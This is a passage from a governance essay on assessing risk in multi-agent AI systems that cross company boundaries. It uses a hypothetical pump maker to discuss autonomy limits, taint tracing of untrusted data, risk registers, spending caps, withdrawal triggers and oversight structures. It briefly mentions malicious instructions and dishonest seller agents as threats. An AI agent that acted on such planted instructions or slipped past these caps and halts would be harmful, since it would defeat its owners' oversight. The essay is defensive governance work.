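The assessor should only then decide how much each agent may do without asking. Suppose the ordering agent can spend $1,000 without approval. In version A, the order goes to a salesperson, who may notice an odd diameter and will probably take a phone call to correct it. In version C, a supplier's agent could accept the same order and pass it to a subcontractor within seconds. The ordering agent has the same autonomy in both versions, but its mistakes are harder to undo in version C. The pump maker might reasonably keep the $1,000 limit for known suppliers and require approval for every order from an unfamiliar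 supplier.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to examine structure first. It argues that the usual division of responsibility between providers and deployers can work at any level of autonomy, as long as agents and human decision-makers don't form feedback loops. It may fail when such loops exist and the combined autonomy passes a threshold. Assessors therefore can't tell from an autonomy level alone whether anyone can be held accountable for a system. The threshold is hard to apply, though, because there is no agreed way to combine the autonomy scores of agents with different owners.

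The assessor shouldn't average the tiers into one rating. If 95% of the pump maker's messages pass between its own agents but all purchases go through the other 5%, an average would make the department look well governed.

### Assess links and shared dependencies as well as agents

The Five Eyes agencies say that analysing components one at a time is not enough and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, the assessor draws a diagram of who controls what, with an arrow for each command, then asks what would happen if each command were missing, wrong, late or cut short.

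STPA can describe version C, because the drawing can include several controllers with nobody above them. The assessor still has to mark which arrows are commands. The pump maker's IT staff can command the ordering agent to stop, but the ordering agent can only ask a supplier's agent to cancel an order, and the assessor should assume that request might fail.

IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. In version C, the sourcing agent might read a seal's description in the public registry and summarise it for the ordering agent, which copies the diameter into an order. The payments agent later matches the invoice to that order. By then the diameter looks like the company's own data, although nobody at the company has checked it. Tracing its route shows where a check would help most, which is probably before the ordering agent commits to a purchase.

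The assessor also needs a list of anything that many agents rely on at once, such as a model, a registry, a tool, a payment service or one busy freight agent. The Five Eyes agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but correlated errors could make that safeguard much weaker than it sounds.

Some dependencies involve no messages between the agents affected. Reid and colleagues imagine a market such as insurance, with a few sellers and many consumers' agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, and most of the agents switch to it. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then does the same. The consumers' agents never communicate with each other, so an assessor who listed only the links between them would miss their shared dependence on the same price signal.

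### Record who can see, stop and answer for each failure

An ordinary risk register has one "owner" for each risk. A revised register needs three entries, because in an open system the party that sees a failure may be unable to stop it, and neither may be responsible for it. These are plausible entries for the pump maker:

| Failure | Version | Who can see it | Who can stop it | Who answers for it |
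|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent asks for the wrong diameter | A | Orchestrator and IT staff | IT staff | Pump maker |
| Stock agent asks for the wrong diameter | B | IT staff, if they monitor the shared database | IT staff | Pump maker |
| Stock agent asks for the wrong diameter | C | Pump maker, then each supplier for its own orders | Pump maker for new orders, suppliers for accepted ones | Pump maker |
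| Public registry lists a wrong specification | C | Registry operator, or buyers who compare deliveries | Operator for the entry, each buyer for its own orders | Unclear |
| Many buyers' agents use up the supply of seals | Any | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, by rationing | Probably nobody |

The registers for versions A and B should also include the shortage. The other buyers' agents could order through ordinary websites, so the pump maker could run out of seals without dealing with another company's agent.

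An entry is of little use unless someone has tested it. An entry that lists "IT staff" should name a person with the authority to halt the agents at any hour, and the company should run a drill to see how long that takes. A registry operator should be listed only if it has agreed to respond. A human reviewer who approves every proposal in three seconds isn't really seeing the failures. To monitor reviewers, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they decide.

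The assessment can list "nobody" as having power over a risk, but the pump maker should then decide whether to avoid the activity, limit what it could lose, or accept the risk in writing. Assigning the risk to a department that has no power over it does not treat the risk.

### Cap exposure to unknown counterparties

Reid and colleagues recommend an explicit policy on which unknown counterparties an agent may deal with, how much may be at stake, what the agent must verify, and when it must withdraw. They leave the numbers to each organisation.

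The pump maker might allow $2,000 per order and $5,000 per unknown seller. It would also need a limit across all unknown sellers, because one dishonest seller could register 40 agents and collect $5,000 through each, or $200,000 in all. A combined limit of $20,000 would cap the loss without anyone having to identify which sellers are the same person.

The limits should be in the payment software, where an agent can't ignore them. IMDA generally prefers fixed rules of this kind to instructions in a prompt, and gives the example of a payroll agent deployed by Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that caps the total the agent may transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Terminal 3 owns the whole process, but a buyer in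 an open market could cap its own agent's payments in the same way.

A spending cap doesn't limit every kind of harm. A $5 seal that fails could ruin a $50,000 pump, so the company should set its caps by the possible loss, not the price. A cap also doesn't protect confidential designs. To protect data, Reid and colleagues suggest letting the agent work with placeholders, such as a code in place of a customer's name. Separate software then fills in only the real values that the recipient is allowed to have.

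Caps disadvantage honest newcomers most. A good but unknown seller can't win a large order, however low its price. The pump maker could raise the limit as a seller builds up a record, but a patient thief would deliver perfectly until the limit was high enough to make theft worthwhile. Larger limits should therefore require something that good behaviour alone can't provide, such as a verified company behind the agent and a contract that a court would enforce.

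### Decide in advance when to withdraw and reassess

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends that an agent's authorisation be able to change with its behaviour, its surroundings and signs of risk. A company can do this only if it has decided beforehand what would lead it to change the authorisation, because during an incident somebody will usually have a reason to delay.

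The pump maker might stop placing orders with unknown sellers if two deliveries in a week fail inspection, if the service that verifies identities goes down, or if nobody is available to approve an unusual order. IMDA likewise recommends refusing actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. A company that withdraws should usually stop making new commitments first. If the pump maker also switched off its payments agent and stopped answering messages, it could turn a problem with one seller into a dispute with all of them.

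For reassessment, IMDA lists four kinds of trigger: technical changes such as a new model, changes in the surroundings, worsening performance, and new regulations. A reworded prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. This works well when the company makes the changes. In version C, most changes happen elsewhere and nobody files a change request, so the pump maker has to look for them. It should also reassess when:

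- a supplier or customer starts using an agent
- one outside agent comes to handle a large share of its orders
- a registry gets a new operator or relaxes its identity checks
- a tool that its agents rely on changes hands

An annual review would be a reasonable backstop, but too slow to be the main method.

### A worked assessment of the three versions

Suppose the pump maker grows until its agents place 1,000 orders a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and each bad order costs it $5,000. All the figures in this example are illustrative. One order a day goes wrong for some routine reason. About once every 500 days, something that every order relies on develops a fault, and all orders are bad until somebody halts them. Then

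average daily loss = L(e + frT)

where L is the loss per bad order, e is the number of routine errors a day, f is the number of common faults a day (1/500), r is the number of orders a day, and T is the time to halt in days.

| Time to halt | Bad orders during the fault | Cost of the fault | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | $35,000 | $5,070 |
| 1 hour | 42 | $208,000 | $5,420 |
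| 6 hours | 250 | $1.25 million | $7,500 |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | $5 million | $15,000 |

Taking six hours to halt instead of 10 minutes makes the fault 36 times as expensive but raises the average by less than half, so an assessor who reported only the average would hide most of the change. The change might not show up in past records at all, because a three-month trial has about an 84% chance of containing no common fault, and even a full year has a 48% chance. Over that time, a company that could halt in 10 minutes might have the same results as one that needed six hours.

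The average is still useful for setting a budget. The faster halt saves about $2,430 a day, or nearly $890,000 a year, which would pay for somebody to watch the agents overnight. But the average doesn't show whether the company could survive losing $1.25 million in a morning, so the register should also give the cost of a single fault.

In version A, a 10-minute response is plausible if the orchestrator compares orders with requests and somebody is on call. If the orchestrator causes the fault, that check may not work, and the company needs an alarm that doesn't depend on the orchestrator. Version B has the same off switch but no agent assigned to compare orders with requests. A monitor on the shared database could make its response about as fast as version A's.

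In version C, the pump maker can switch off its ordering agent just as quickly, but most of the six hours would pass before anyone noticed a problem. If the public registry lists the wrong diameter, the company's logs will look like a normal morning's purchasing, and the first sign of trouble may be a complaint from the factory floor. Version A could also take six hours if nobody was on duty. The company should replace both times with ones measured in its own drills.

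An exposure cap can limit the loss even when nobody notices the fault. Suppose the software counts each order as open until a separate check confirms the specification, and stops buying when 20 orders are open. If the check takes 20 minutes, about 14 orders are normally open, so the cap would only occasionally delay a purchase. During a fault, bad orders would fail the check and stay open, so buying would stop after 20 of them. The fault would cost at most $100,000, and the average daily loss would be no more than $5,200.

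The cap on open orders works only if the check is quick and independent. If the check took a day, 1,000 orders would normally be open, and a cap of 20 would shut down the business. If the check used the diameter from the same faulty registry, it would confirm every bad order and the cap would never apply. The pump maker should check orders against its own engineering drawings.

### Keeping agents out of open networks

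These steps help one company protect itself, but they don't settle whether organisations should send agents into open networks at all, or who should govern those networks if they do.

The simplest policy is for an organisation to let its agents deal only with agents it owns or has an agreement with, which is close to the Five Eyes position. A less strict policy is to use the tightly restricted agent that Reid and colleagues describe, which might deal with unfamiliar agents but have no power to issue refunds.

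Stability Solutions, a data company in IMDA's case studies, lets its internal agents see as much company information as possible. Its first public-facing agent gets a separate, selected set of data, and employees read outsiders' messages before the agent does. This review protects well against malicious instructions, but it requires people to read every message, and the company expects to stop doing it as the agent improves.

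A company that stays out of decentralized agent systems loses some flexibility and perhaps access to some cheaper suppliers. For most companies this loss is probably small now, because few suppliers require their customers to use an agent. It will grow if more trade moves to agents, and companies that stay out may then pay higher prices.

A ban on dealing with outside agents may also be hard to enforce, because a supplier's "sales assistant" could be an undeclared agent. It also cannot protect a company from a shortage or price spiral caused by other companies' agents. But for an organisation with a lot to lose and little to gain from unfamiliar suppliers, a ban is still the best default.

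### Building common infrastructure

Governments and companies could instead restore some of a global arbiter's powers through a common identity service, shared monitoring and circuit breakers. Each measure would move part of version C towards federated governance, without anyone having to own all the agents.

Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt as a precedent for the identity service. Websites need certificates to offer encrypted connections, and Let's Encrypt made them widespread by issuing them free and automatically. The researchers suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to do something similar for agents, but no such body has taken this on. The precedent is encouraging about cost and adoption but less so about trust, because these certificates show who controls a web address, not whether the owner is honest.

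Shared monitoring is harder to justify to the companies being monitored. To spot ten manufacturers building a joint freight calendar, the monitor would need to see their bookings, which reveal much about their business. Reid and colleagues write more generally that agents need to share context to coordinate but often disclose private information when they do. Companies might accept a monitor that received only totals, but this would make some patterns harder to find.

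Everybody would also come to depend on the infrastructure. A mistake by the identity service could lock thousands of honest agents out of the market, and an attacker who took over the service could let in any number of dishonest ones. Its operator could favour some companies over others. If the big software vendors each adopted a different standard, their systems might be incompatible and lock in their customers.

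These objections are much stronger against a system-wide halt, which needs nearly everyone to take part, than against an identity service. An identity service is useful even if only some agents join, and companies can use it for their own agents in the meantime. It makes sense to start with identity and incident reporting.

### Relying on many overlapping authorities

Reid and colleagues focus most on polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies each govern part of what agents do and participation is voluntary. To take part, an agent must be able to connect to infrastructure that supports the standards its owner has adopted, find other agents that have adopted them, and verify that those agents comply.

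For example, the pump maker's agent might accept a seller only if one organisation vouches for the seller's identity, another has inspected its products and an insurer covers its mistakes. A card company would process the payment. None of these four organisations could halt the seller's agent, but each could withdraw its approval or service. A seller that lost the support of all four would find it hard to do business with anyone who used the same standards.

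The main advantage of having several bodies vet sellers is that one may catch what another misses. If three bodies each catch a dishonest seller 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the seller only 2.7% of the time. If they all rely on the same reputation scores, all three could miss the seller 30% of the time. Approval from three bodies may therefore be little better evidence of honesty than approval from one, so an assessor should ask where each body gets its information.

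*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes a protocol that avoids relying on a central authority. Participants in different organisations hold those who exercise authority to account by recomputing their decisions. This could expose a registry that applied its own rules unfairly, but it wouldn't by itself reveal that the rules were bad or that the original information was false.

Having several authorities also means several sets of fees, tests and rules, which burden small companies most. The rules may conflict, or leave a gap that each authority expects another to cover. The seal shortage is an example of such a gap, because all 40 buyers could have passed every identity check and product inspection. Agents whose owners want no oversight can also choose not to join.

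Participants may also capture the authorities. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with good reputations attract more business, which further improves their reputations regardless of the quality of their work. Early habits can also become rules that favour the first participants. Reid and colleagues suggest corrections such as capping reputation scores or resetting them periodically, but in a polycentric system it is often unclear who has the authority to impose them.

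Oversight divided among independent authorities is the most likely arrangement in practice, if only because it develops when nobody is in charge, but that is a weak reason to choose it. It can work reasonably well for buying ordinary goods, where several bodies already have power over payments and contracts. It is much less convincing for fast-spreading failures, because the authorities would have to agree on a response while the failure was under way.

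### Whether new rules are premature

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Companies seldom connect agents on purpose, even internally, and researchers haven't settled how new the risks are. Rules written now might lock in the wrong technical design while protecting against problems that never develop. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Existing contract and liability law already covers many of the likely disputes.

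The case for acting early is that conventions are easier to shape before everyone depends on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* finds that governance already lags behind the way organisations grant autonomy to agents. But some rules may be worse than none, because a bad standard can be hard to remove.

The objection that it is too early to act is strongest against detailed, compulsory technical standards for all agents and weak against the changes to a company's own assessment. Asking suppliers whether they use agents, adding two columns to a risk register and setting a spending cap take little effort and are useful even if open networks stay small.

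Governments could pay for trials of identity services and set up voluntary incident reporting without requiring anyone to adopt a particular design. They could delay compulsory rules until dealings between agents with different owners reach an agreed volume. Nobody is currently responsible for measuring that volume, but payment companies that can already recognise purchases by agents could provide a first estimate.
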